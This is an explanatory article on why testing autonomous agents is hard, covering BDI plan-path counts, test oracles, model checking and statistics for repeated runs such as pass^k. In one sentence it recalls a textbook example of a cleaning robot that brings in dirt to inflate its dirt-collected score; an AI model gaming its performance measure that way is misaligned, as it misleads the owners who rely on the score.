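# Testing autonomous agents: why it lags behind conventional software testing, and what search-based tests and utility measures add

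## What an autonomous agent is and what a test of one must decide

An autonomous agent is a program that perceives an environment and chooses its own actions there to pursue goals. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars run such programs. In the 2020s, "agent" has come to mean mainly a large language model together with a harness, the ordinary code that runs tools for the model, keeps its memory and enforces rules. Software testing means running a program on selected cases and checking whether it behaves as it should. Programmers have tested conventional software this way for decades, and since the 2000s researchers have argued that methods for testing agents lag behind.

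### A robot that cleans floors

Most of the basic vocabulary comes from a textbook. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their introduction to artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Take a robot that vacuums an office. Its sensors register whether the patch of floor beneath it is dirty and how much charge the battery holds, and its actions are to move, to suck and to recharge. The task environment is everything outside the robot that it perceives and acts on while it works: rooms, chairs, dirt, the charging point, people walking through. A goal is a state that the robot has to bring about, such as a clean floor. A plan is a sequence of actions and sub-goals for getting there, and a history is the record of what the robot perceived and did in one run. (Writers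 on language-model agents usually call the history a trace or a trajectory.)

Someone outside the robot has to decide what counts as cleaning well. Russell and Norvig call that standard the performance measure and warn that it is easy to choose a bad one. If the owner measures the weight of dirt collected in an eight-hour shift, a clever robot could carry in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up and score very well. The owner cares about how clean the floor is, which is harder to measure than the weight of a dust bag. When the owner measures also matters, since a score taken after one hour favours robots that start fast and then do little.

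A measure can also cover several conflicting goals. In *A Problem-solving Agent to Test Rational Agents*, Silveira, de Campos and Cortés (2014) score a simulated cleaning robot separately on cleaning and on energy. The robot loses one energy point and gains two cleaning points when it sucks up dirt. Standing idle on a dirty patch uses no energy but loses one cleaning point, so a robot scored on energy alone would do best by never moving.

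Agents differ in how they choose actions. A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to what it currently perceives, such as sucking when the patch is dirty. A model-based reflex agent also keeps an internal record of what it cannot currently perceive, so it can skip a corner it has just cleaned. A goal-based agent works out which actions would lead to a goal state, such as a clean floor before the staff arrive. A utility-based agent puts a number on each possible outcome, so it can accept a slightly dustier floor in exchange for a quieter or cheaper run.

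There is no sharp line between agents and ordinary software. Russell and Norvig treat even a calculator's square-root key as a very simple agent, whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is displaying a number. But the calculator lacks autonomy. In their usage, a system is more autonomous the more its own experience, rather than built-in knowledge, determines what it does.

### How a conventional test reaches a verdict

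Testing is at its easiest with something like a calculator's square root key. The tester puts the program into a known state, gives it an input and compares the output with the correct one. For a square root, the comparison takes one line of code, which squares the output and checks that the result matches the input to, say, fifteen decimal places.

The oracle is whatever does the comparing. *SWEBOK v4*, a guide to the accepted body of knowledge in software engineering, allows any human or mechanical agent to be the oracle if it can decide whether the program behaved correctly. The oracle may be a written specification, a model of the expected behaviour or a person looking at a screen. If it cannot decide, the verdict is "inconclusive". The guide also defines a test case broadly, to include the input values, the conditions and timing of the run, the procedure and the expected outcome.

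Nobody can run every possible case, so testers also need a rule for when to stop. The usual one is coverage, the share of a program's lines, branches or paths that the tests exercise. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives a minimal example of a program that reads a value, checks a condition, does A if the condition holds and B if it does not, and then does C. The program has two paths, and a single test would leave either A or B unexecuted, so an adequate test set needs at least two tests.

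Tests that cover every path through a program can still leave much of its behaviour unchecked. A one-line program that replaces *x* with its square has a single path, which one test covers, but that test tries only one of endlessly many values of *x*. A stricter measure is the mutation score, which counts how many deliberately planted faults the tests detect.

### What changes when the program chooses

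Cu Duy Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2009 proposed evolving hard test cases for agents, illustrate the difference with data compression. A conventional compression function turns the same file into the same output every time. A tester can judge it with two fixed checks that will work as well next year as today, such as whether decompressing the output restores the original file and whether the output is smaller.

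An agent given the same job may use one algorithm this week and another next week, once it has learned of a better one, or it may delegate the job to another agent that it has found to be faster. A tester who saved last week's output as the expected answer will then record a failure when nothing has gone wrong. The two checks are still useful, but they no longer cover everything a user would want to know, such as whether it was sensible to give this particular file to an unfamiliar agent.

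Several separate difficulties sit inside that example, and they call for different remedies.

An agent's behaviour varies between runs. The simplest cleaner that Silveira and colleagues tested moves in a random direction whenever the patch beneath it is clean, so two runs in identical rooms produce different routes. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which has the same effect on a larger scale. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that repeated executions of one test may differ in the final output, the tools the agent used and its reasoning. When such a test fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, an unlucky sample or something in the environment. A single pass is equally hard to interpret. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that if an agent randomises, an observer has to present the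 same percepts several times to learn its average behaviour.

An agent's history also matters, even if the agent has no randomness. Winikoff and Cranefield study BDI agents, whose programs consist of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the plans they have adopted). Their example agent has the goal of getting home and three plans for it. It can take the train if one is imminent, cycle if it has a bicycle and there is no rain, or take the bus, which it can always try. Suppose it walks to the station and finds the trains delayed. It is raining, so the agent can't cycle and tries the bus. The buses are on strike, but the rain has stopped by then, so the agent cycles home.

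Testing the cycling plan at the start of a run shows little about how it works after two other plans have failed, when the agent is at a bus stop and the bicycle may be somewhere else. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore count whole paths through an agent program instead of single branches, and the number of paths is enormous.

A test also needs an oracle, and a stored answer will not do because many different outcomes can be acceptable. Huo and colleagues call correctness in language-model agents "distributional rather than point-valued", and add that it can depend on who is asking, since an answer that suits a product manager may not suit a technical lead. The oracle has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real failures. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a wrong oracle rejects valid behaviour or overlooks a defect. Somebody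 therefore has to test the oracle too. A common alternative to a stored answer is to score the behaviour and require a minimum quality.

Last, the space of environments is vast. A test input for the cleaning robot is a furnished office, rather than a number as it is for the calculator. Even an unfurnished office, reduced to a five-by-five grid of squares that are each clean or dirty, has 2²⁵ possible arrangements, or about 33.6 million. Russell and Norvig note that one could, in principle, find out exactly what an agent does by recording its response to every possible sequence of percepts. For an agent that only plays chess, they estimate that this table would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

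Not every agent presents all of these difficulties. A reflex robot with fixed rules will do the same thing each time it is placed in the same undisturbed room, so the only difficulty in testing it is the number of possible rooms. A language-model agent that works for an hour on someone's files presents all of the difficulties.

### Reaching the goal and behaving correctly

A test of an agent checks whether its behaviour conformed to the specification. Success in a BDI system is different: a run counts as successful when the agent carries out a plan and achieves its goal. Winikoff and Cranefield use two traffic controllers to show why a test oracle should not pass or fail an agent simply on whether it reached its goal.

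A test oracle that checks only whether an agent achieved its goals can give the wrong verdict. A traffic controller might achieve a goal by setting every signal at an intersection to green, and the oracle would pass it even though this behaviour is dangerous and plainly incorrect. Another controller might have the goal of routing cars from A to B when an accident has blocked a key bridge between them. Failing to achieve the goal is then rational and correct, but the oracle would fail the controller for it.

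To get both verdicts right, an oracle needs information that the goal does not contain. At the intersection, it needs a rule that conflicting signals must never be green together, and it must check this throughout the run because the final state may look harmless. At the bridge, it needs confirmation that no acceptable route was open. A tester who placed the accident in a simulation may know this, but in a real city it can be hard to establish even afterwards.

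A test must also consider what the agent could have known. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. His decision to cross was rational, because he could perceive no warning. They do not excuse someone who steps into a busy road without looking, since looking was both possible and sensible. Judging an agent fairly therefore means examining its history, including information it could have gathered but did not, as well as the end state.

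### The claim that testing lags

Researchers have complained about a lack of proper methods for testing agents since the goal-based agents of the 2000s. Nguyen (2009), in *Testing Techniques for Software Agents*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Trento, wrote that engineers lacked both a structured process for testing agents and techniques suited to programs that are autonomous, decentralised and collaborative. Five years later Silveira and colleagues wrote that standard testing techniques are difficult to apply to such agents and do not guarantee their reliability, and that little had been done to develop methods for testing how well they perform. Huo and colleagues make a similar case about the language-model agents of 2026. They find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has had enough testing, and describe the available tools as immature.

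These statements are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Silveira and colleagues cite the 2009 work of Nguyen and colleagues for both the difficulty and the lack of methods, so the two sources are not independent. The thesis and the 2014 paper also each propose a technique to fill the gap, and anyone proposing such a technique has good reason to describe the gap as wide. The claim may still be true, but in this form it is specialists' considered opinion, with little measurement to support it.

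A fair objection is that the comparison makes conventional software look easier to test than it is. *SWEBOK v4* warns, about software in general, that a program may react to the same input with different behaviours, that the set of possible executions is usually infinite and that an oracle cannot always reach a verdict. Missing oracles are common enough to have their own literature. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to automate the judgement that a human must otherwise make. Programmers have also long used the name "flaky tests" for tests that pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the program. Huo and colleagues themselves draw the comparison with flaky tests.

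The objection is strongest against the formula "same input, different behaviour". An earlier edition of the guide's testing chapter, SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, adopts the convention that "input" includes the state of the program wherever that state matters. Under this convention, much of the compression agent's inconsistency disappears. Its knowledge had changed, so the input had changed, and a tester who could restore last week's knowledge might well get last week's output back. Any real randomness in the agent's choices would remain. Restoring the state is also hard in practice, because it is large, the agent keeps altering it while it works, and some of it belongs to other people's systems, which no tester can reset. This seems to be a difference of degree from conventional software, though possibly a very large one.

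Autonomous agents may be harder to test in principle than conventional software, and the testing they actually get may also be worse. Either claim could be true without the other, and each needs different evidence.

Mathematical analysis can show how hard agents are to test in principle. It can compare the number of paths through an agent program with the number through a conventional program of the same size, or calculate how many failure-free runs would justify a given bound on the failure rate. Its results are exact, but they depend on assumptions that need defending, such as that tests should cover every path. Controlled experiments can compare two testing methods on the same agent with the same budget by counting the failures each one finds. They can show that a new method helps, but not how far agent testing had lagged behind conventional testing.

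Direct evidence of how well agents are tested today comes from measuring real test suites. These measurements show which parts of an agent the tests exercise, which parts they miss, and how that compares with conventional projects. Surveys can add developers' own reasons, though developers may not do what they report. Reports from trials and everyday use come closest to what people ultimately care about because they record failures that the tests missed, but they include only failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

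## Counting the ways an agent program can run

The most detailed mathematical argument that agents are hard to test concerns BDI agents. Winikoff and Cranefield chose them because BDI platforms follow a well-defined procedure for picking and carrying out plans, so everything an agent might do can be counted. They consider a set of tests adequate if it covers every path through the program, and they call a program hard to test if an adequate set would be infeasibly large. The difficulty of testing an agent can therefore be calculated from the number of paths.

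### How a BDI agent runs

A programmer gives a BDI agent a library of plans. Each plan responds to an event, such as the arrival of a new goal. It also has a context condition, which states when the agent may use the plan, and a body, which is a sequence of steps. Each step is either an action, which can succeed or fail, or a sub-goal, for which the agent must find another plan. For the agent that wants to get home, the cycling plan responds to the goal "get home". Its context condition is that the agent has a bicycle and it is not raining, and its body is the single action of cycling.

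When a goal arrives, the agent collects the plans that respond to it and discards those whose context conditions are false at that moment. It picks one of the remaining plans, called applicable plans, and works through the steps in its body in order. If every step succeeds, the agent has achieved the goal.

If a step fails, the agent abandons the plan and goes back to the library. It checks the context conditions again, because the situation may have changed, and picks an applicable plan it has not yet tried. The goal fails only when there is no such plan. If that goal was itself a step in a larger plan, the larger plan fails too, and the agent looks for an alternative to it in the same way.

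Many, but not all, BDI platforms retry like this. The Jason language lets programmers write a separate plan for each kind of failure, and 2APL has rules that rewrite a failed plan into a different one. Winikoff and Cranefield leave these mechanisms out of their analysis because the effect of each depends on what the programmer wrote.

### The goal-plan tree

One can draw an agent's options as a goal-plan tree, with a goal at the top, the plans for it below, and each plan's sub-goals below those. Achieving a goal takes only one working plan, but every step of that plan must succeed. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a 2026 paper, still describes this tree as a standard abstraction of many BDI platforms.

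Winikoff and Cranefield assume that the tree is uniform so that they can derive formulas from it. Every goal has *j* applicable plans. Every plan above the bottom level has *k* sub-goals, with *ℓ* actions before the first, *ℓ* between each consecutive pair and *ℓ* after the last. A bottom-level plan has only *ℓ* actions. The depth *d* is the number of layers of goals. With *j* = 2, *k* = 2, *ℓ* = 1 and *d* = 3, the tree has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. A run with no failures performs 13 of those actions.

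A path is the sequence of actions the agent attempts in one run, together with whether each succeeded. Two runs that try the same plans in a different order therefore follow different paths.

### The recurrences

The count starts at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. Suppose that a plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, and that a goal has *j* such plans. The goal fails only if all *j* plans fail, and the agent may try them in any order, so the number of failed paths through the goal is

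F = j! × fʲ

The goal succeeds if the plan that the agent tries first succeeds, or if one plan fails and the next succeeds, and so on down to the last plan. Counting the possible orders gives

S = j·s + j(j−1)·f·s + … + j!·fʲ⁻¹·s

Now take a larger plan that has *k* of these goals as its sub-goals. It succeeds only if all of them do, and an action can succeed in only one way, so the larger plan has

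s′ = Sᵏ

successful paths. It can fail at any of its *ℓ* opening actions. After those come *k* repeated stretches, each made of one sub-goal and the *ℓ* actions that follow it. A stretch can fail in F ways inside the sub-goal, or in *ℓ* ways after any of the S ways in which the sub-goal succeeds. Each of these possibilities has to be multiplied by the number of ways in which the earlier sub-goals could have succeeded:

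f′ = ℓ + (F + ℓ·S) × (1 + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹)

A plan at the bottom has s = 1 and f = ℓ. From there, one alternates between the goal and plan formulas until reaching the top.

With *j* = *k* = 2 and *ℓ* = 1, the counts can be worked out by hand. A bottom plan is a single action, which succeeds in one way and fails in one way. The goal above it has two such plans, A and B. It can succeed in four ways: A works, B works, A fails and then B works, or B fails and then A works. It can fail in two ways, because both plans must fail and the agent can try them in either order.

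One level up, a plan consists of an action, a sub-goal, an action, a sub-goal and a final action. It can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. The first action can fail in 1 way and the first sub-goal in 2. The middle action can fail after any of the 4 ways the first sub-goal can succeed. The second sub-goal adds 4 × 2 = 8 failures and the final action adds 4 × 4 = 16, for a total of 31 ways to fail.

The goal at the top of the depth-2 tree has two of these plans. It can succeed in 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 ways and fail in 2 × 31² = 1,922 ways. Repeating the calculation gives the counts for depth 3. Without retrying, a goal succeeds or fails with whichever plan the agent picked, so S = j·s and F = j·f, and the counts stay far lower.

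| Depth | Successful paths, no retrying | Failed paths, no retrying | Successful paths, retrying | Failed paths, retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | about 6.33 × 10¹² | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

Winikoff and Cranefield expected the count to grow with the depth and breadth of the tree. They did not expect failure handling to matter so much. Their formula for adding one more plan to a goal makes the reason visible. If a goal with *j* plans has S(j) successful paths, then

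S(j+1) = (j+1) × (s + f·S(j))

so each extra plan multiplies the total by more than (j+1)·f. In the depth-3 tree, each plan directly below the top goal can fail in 3,019,651 ways. Giving the top goal a third plan of the same kind would multiply its successful paths by more than nine million.

The model was checked against JACK, a commercial BDI platform, by building two small trees in it and forcing the program through every possible choice. JACK produced 6 paths for one tree and 162 for the other, as the model had predicted. This is good evidence that the formulas describe how a real platform executes plans, but it doesn't show what shape real agents' trees have.

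Several of the model's simplifications make the count too low. The model has an agent pursue its sub-goals one after another, but some agents pursue them in parallel, and two sub-goals of five actions each can interleave in 252 ways. The model also doesn't let a plan call on the goal it serves, since that would make the tree infinite. When Winikoff and Cranefield relaxed that restriction, a tree with just two plans of one action each had about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths of at most 62 actions.

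### Why fewer failures can be harder to test

Retrying creates many more ways to fail but makes failure much less likely. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate this for a tree with *j* = *k* = 3 and *ℓ* = 1, assuming each action fails 5% of the time. At depth 3, a run in which no action fails takes 25 actions. If the agent cannot retry, all 25 must succeed, which happens in about 28% of runs (0.95²⁵), so the other 72% fail.

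If the agent can retry, a goal fails only when all three of its plans fail. A bottom-level goal then fails with a probability of 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. Plans higher up are less reliable because they contain more steps, and at the top each one fails about 20% of the time. The whole tree fails only when all three top-level plans do, which happens 0.81% of the time, or roughly 0.2³. Making the tree deeper hardly changes this rate, which is 0.86% at depth 4 with retrying, compared with 98% without.

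Such a low failure rate is very good for the user but makes the agent harder to test. The 0.81% of runs that fail are spread over about 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ different paths. Ten thousand runs would produce, on average, about 81 failures, and the tester would have no reason to think that these resembled the failures still to come. "Failed" here means that the agent did not reach its goal, which may be correct behaviour. But the tester needs to know what the agent does as its options run out, for example whether it stops somewhere safe, and ordinary runs seldom get that far.

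The probabilities depend on two assumptions that favour the agent. Winikoff and Cranefield treat action failures as independent, but one cause often defeats several plans. A storm that delays the trains may well stop the buses too. The 0.81% failure rate also depends on an untried plan always being applicable. If there is a 5% chance that no plan applies each time the agent looks for one, the failure rate of the depth-3 tree rises to 12.8%, still far below the 86% it would be without retrying.

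The path count has a weakness in the other direction, because it gives equal weight to every path, including those on which almost everything goes wrong. In the tree with *j* = *k* = *d* = 3, more than 40% of the actions on most paths fail. An agent whose actions fail 5% of the time will almost never follow such a path.

Winikoff and Cranefield anticipated this and recounted only the paths on which at most 10% of actions fail. That left about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths and 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ failed ones. The restriction removes nearly all the paths but still leaves far more than anyone could test.

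### Conventional programs and a real workflow

Large numbers of paths are common in software, so the claim that agents are harder to test needs a comparison with other programs. Winikoff and Cranefield compare BDI programs with procedural ones, which run statements in sequence and use "if" to choose between alternatives. Running two pieces of a procedural program in sequence multiplies their numbers of paths, and choosing between them adds those numbers. The procedural program with the most paths for its size is a sequence of three-way choices. With 62 statements, it has twenty three-way choices and one two-way choice, giving 2 × 3²⁰ = 6,973,568,802 paths.

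The BDI tree with 62 actions has about 2.5 × 10¹³ paths, counting both successful and failed ones, which is roughly 3,500 times the procedural figure. That figure is also a maximum that few programs come near. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is 4.4.

The result depends on retrying, without which the same BDI tree has only 742 paths, far below the procedural maximum. The procedural programs in this comparison also had no exception handling, the usual way conventional software recovers from errors. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, added exception handling and found that BDI programs still had more paths, even when the procedural programs were contrived to have as many as possible.

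Another reservation is that both papers match programs by size, counting actions in the agent and statements in the conventional program, rather than by what the programs can do. A BDI platform handles retrying itself, so a short program gets a great deal of flexible behaviour. A programmer who wrote out all of that behaviour in a procedural language would need a longer program, which would presumably have a similar number of paths. The comparison therefore supports the claim that BDI programs are harder to test than conventional programs of the same length, but it does not show whether they are harder to test than conventional programs that do the same job.

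Real agents also do not have uniform trees. Winikoff and Cranefield found a public tree for an industrial agent at Daimler, the car manufacturer, which had used BDI agents to manage a business process. Daimler's developers reported 60 goals, but the published diagram shows 57. The number of ways the agent can run depends on how many actions each plan contains, which the diagram does not show.

| Actions per plan in the Daimler workflow | Successful paths, no retrying | Successful paths, retrying | Failed paths, retrying |
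|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294,912 | about 9.66 × 10¹¹ | about 6.27 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 294,912 | about 6.28 × 10¹⁵ | about 8.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 294,912 | about 2.98 × 10²⁰ | about 9.69 × 10²⁰ |

Winikoff and Cranefield call this space "somewhat smaller" than that of uniform trees, which understates the difference. A uniform tree of 91 goals has around 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths. With one action per plan, the 57-goal Daimler workflow has fewer successful paths than the uniform tree of 21 goals. The workflow branches less because it offers a choice of plans only at the lowest level. Winikoff and Cranefield consider their figures for the workflow underestimates because the real plans contained decisions that they did not count.

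Even the lowest of these counts is over a trillion, so testing every path would still be impossible. But this is a single application, and its developers' complaints about testing do not show that the number of paths was the cause. The much larger numbers for uniform trees are more useful for illustrating how fast the formula grows than for estimating the number of paths in real agents.

### Whether a tester needs every path

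The weakest part of the argument is its standard, that tests must cover every path. This criterion is so strict that conventional software is infeasible to test by it as well. A procedural program of 62 statements can have up to seven billion paths, and one of 363 statements can have up to about 5 × 10⁵⁷. Programmers ship such programs anyway, after testing them against a weaker criterion.

The usual weaker rule is branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch at least once but not in every combination. This can require far fewer tests. In the row of twenty three-way choices, a tester who can set each choice freely needs only three: one that takes the first option at every choice, one that takes the second and one that takes the third.

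When Winikoff repeated the analysis with this criterion, the depth-3 tree with about 2.5 × 10¹³ paths needed only 141 tests. An earlier version of the calculation, in *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), had given 78. Larger trees need a few thousand tests, which Winikoff considers feasible. Disabling failure handling, which had drastically cut the path count, made little difference to the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

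He also compared these figures with those for procedural programs of the same size. Studies of real object-oriented code had found that between 0.25% and 1% of statements are exception handlers, so he took 1% as realistic and calculated the maximum number of tests such a program could need.

| Plans per goal, sub-goals per plan, depth | Actions or statements | Tests for every branch, BDI program | Tests for every branch, procedural program with 1% exception handlers |
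|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 141 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

The BDI program needs more tests in three of the four rows. The difference is slight in the top row and clear in the two rows where each goal has three plans. The procedural figures are maximums, so a typical conventional program would need fewer tests than the table shows, which strengthens Winikoff's argument. Still, a factor of two or three is far smaller than the factor of 3,500 for the smallest tree under the path criterion. By this measure, BDI programs are moderately harder to test than conventional ones, and not in every case.

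Winikoff and Cranefield prefer paths because an agent's history can change how a plan works, and branch coverage ignores most of that history. It only requires the cycling plan to succeed once and fail once, at any point in a run. They also point out that their trees have no loops, so the number of paths is finite and the usual objection to path coverage, that a program with loops has infinitely many paths, doesn't apply.

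The point about history is sound, but it shows only that some combinations of earlier failures matter, which doesn't justify counting every path separately. If two histories leave the agent in the same place, with the same surroundings, beliefs and remaining plans, whatever comes next needs to be tested only once.

Winikoff and Cranefield wonder whether the behaviour space has a structure that testers could exploit, but leave this to future research. For the 21-goal tree, an adequate number of tests lies somewhere between the minimum of 141, which is too few, and the maximum of 2.5 × 10¹³, which is more than necessary. Neither paper establishes how many would be enough.

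### What Winikoff and Cranefield suggest instead

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible, and they consider alternatives. Keeping the trees shallow and sparse, or turning off retrying, would reduce the number of paths but also remove the flexibility and robustness that make BDI agents worth building. Testing each sub-goal separately does not solve the problem either, because it is hard to reproduce every situation in which the agent may pursue that sub-goal.

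They also consider cleverer testing, such as using a model of the environment to predict which actions are likely to fail, or evolving test cases that are hard for the agent. They are not optimistic about this, given the number of paths, but their pessimism comes from judging tests by path coverage. A tester who wants to find serious failures rather than cover every path may still gain a lot from choosing tests well.

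They also suggest accepting the uncertainty and building protection around the agent. Nobody can guarantee how a pilot or a surgeon will behave in every situation, so aircraft carry co-pilots and hospitals double-check information. An agent whose mistakes could do serious harm needs similar precautions.

The remaining suggestion is to supplement testing with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. The most common method for agents is model checking, in which a program called a model checker works out every state the agent program can reach and checks whether the property holds in all possible executions. A model checker can handle more paths than a tester can, partly because many paths lead to the same state, which it needs to examine only once.

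In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that these methods were not ready for agents of industrial size. One model checker they discuss, built by Bordini and colleagues in 2003, did not cover failure handling, even though failure handling makes the number of paths explode.

Newer tools can check agents that recover from failure by choosing other plans. *CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) presents a model checker for a BDI language with this behaviour. The tool builds the set of all possible executions. A programmer writes a requirement in structured English, such as that in all possible executions the agent eventually believes it is at work, and the tool translates it into logic and checks it. It can repeat the check for several starting situations, such as with and without a car or a bus strike. The published example is small, with three plans of one action each.

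In *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (2025), Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu extend their tool to deal with chance. Their example is a robotic submarine that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. Far above the seabed, it sees more of the pipeline but less accurately, while close to the seabed, weeds are more likely to foul its thrusters. The tool calculates the probability that the submarine completes its mission and finds the choices that maximise it. To keep the number of states finite, they assume that no plan in the library is recursive.

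A wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites shows what verification delivers in practice. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a small BDI agent that watches for obstacles and can override the robot's navigation software. The agent has a single plan, which is to stop when something is too close. They checked the agent with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that explores every execution of the agent's actual program code. They did not try to verify the navigation software, which relies on probabilistic methods.

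The robot was required to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 cm. AJPF cannot express explicit times, so the researchers proved that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually *believes* that it has stopped. This would also be true of an agent that stopped a minute late or wrongly believed it had stopped. The proof also leaves out the laser sensor, whose readings the researchers replaced with a simple "too close" signal.

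They acknowledged these gaps and also tested the robot in the laboratory, where it stopped every time they moved an obstacle into its path. They also point out that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, since it may be next to a hazard.

So the state of the art in these cases is to verify a small component that makes critical decisions and test the rest. Developers still choose BDI agents because they allow this kind of verification. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), for example, recommends them partly because AJPF can check the same code that will run.

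Scale and environment are still the main obstacles to verification. Archibald, Calder and colleagues note in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* that most approaches cover only some of the environments an agent might meet. For multi-agent systems, *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) warns that model checking can be as intractable as achieving substantial test coverage. It instead proposes proof assistants, which are programs in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks it.

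### Agents without a plan library

All of these counts assume that a programmer wrote the agent's plans in advance. Winikoff and Cranefield limit their conclusions to BDI agents and leave other kinds to future work. A language-model agent usually composes its steps as it runs, so it has no fixed number of plans per goal or sub-goals per plan to put into the formulas.

One of their side results concerns an agent that, after a failure, starts again without remembering which plans it has tried. Such an agent can repeat the same failing plan forever, so it has infinitely many paths. A language-model agent can also run the same failing command repeatedly. Only a limit on the number of steps would keep its path count finite, and the count would then depend mostly on that limit and on how many different outputs the model can produce at each step. It would be huge for good and bad agents alike, and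 so useless for comparing them. A tester can still measure branch coverage of the harness, which is ordinary code, but that misses the many decisions made inside the model.

Formal verification has a related difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that someone must first build a formal model of the agent, either from records of its plans or by defining one in advance. A model built from records may lack behaviour that the agent has not shown yet. A model defined in advance can include the language model as a component whose choices the checker cannot predict. If the checker allows that component to choose any action, it can still prove useful properties of the harness, for example that no message goes out before the user has logged in, but it cannot prove that the agent will choose sensibly among the actions the harness permits.

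Retrying may well make failures rarer in language-model agents too, since they also recover from many errors by trying something else. But the BDI figures cannot show how much rarer, because they are based on the assumption that one action's failure does not make the next more likely to fail. A language model that has misunderstood its task is likely to repeat that mistake in every new attempt.

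## How much confidence repeated runs can give

A tester who cannot cover every path through an agent can still estimate how often it fails. Estimating this requires no knowledge of the program's structure, so the method works as well for a language model as for a library of plans. The tester puts the agent in a situation, records whether it passes, resets everything and repeats the run. The simplest model assumes that the agent has a fixed probability *p* of failing in that situation, and that the result of one run does not affect the others.

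### What a series of passes shows

Under these assumptions, an agent gets through *n* runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce *n* straight passes less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five passes give a bound of about 45%, which is very weak evidence. Even an agent that fails four times in ten would pass all five runs about 8% of the time. (Both of the early experiments on searching for hard cases used five runs per test case.)

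| Passes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For long series the bound is close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many runs. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of runs a little. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same bound to agents trained by trial and error, gives about 45 failure-free runs for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) arrives at the same figure of 299 for harmful behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs instead of 299 to get the bound below 1%.

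The 95% refers to the method, not the agent, and means that a tester who always used this rule would set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. This holds only if the runs are independent. If one run leaves behind a file that the next run reads, the series provides less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know whether a change has made their agent worse. Suppose that its success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. The standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is

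n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (its power). So the developer needs about 200 runs of each version. With 20 runs of each, the test would detect the fall only about one time in seven. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 680 runs of each.

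Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses such paired tests, and some regression-testing tools for agents use similar statistics.

Comparisons based on one run per task can easily rank agents in the wrong order. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares agents that diagnose the causes of faults in computer systems. One agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three passes with the same model, while another ranged from 66% to 71%. A single run of each could have favored either agent.

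### Succeeding every time

Someone who hands an agent the same kind of job every day needs it to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems, where a developer can run tests on eight attempts and keep one that works. It doesn't suit a customer-service agent that issues refunds, because each refund takes effect before anyone can choose among the attempts.

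Pass^k can be estimated from recorded runs as the fraction of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is (12 × 11)/(20 × 19), or about 35%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 43%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

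They also warn against calculating pass^k from an average over different tasks. An agent that always passes nine tasks and always fails a tenth has an average pass rate of 90%, and its pass^8 is also 90%. Raising the average to the eighth power would wrongly give 43%.

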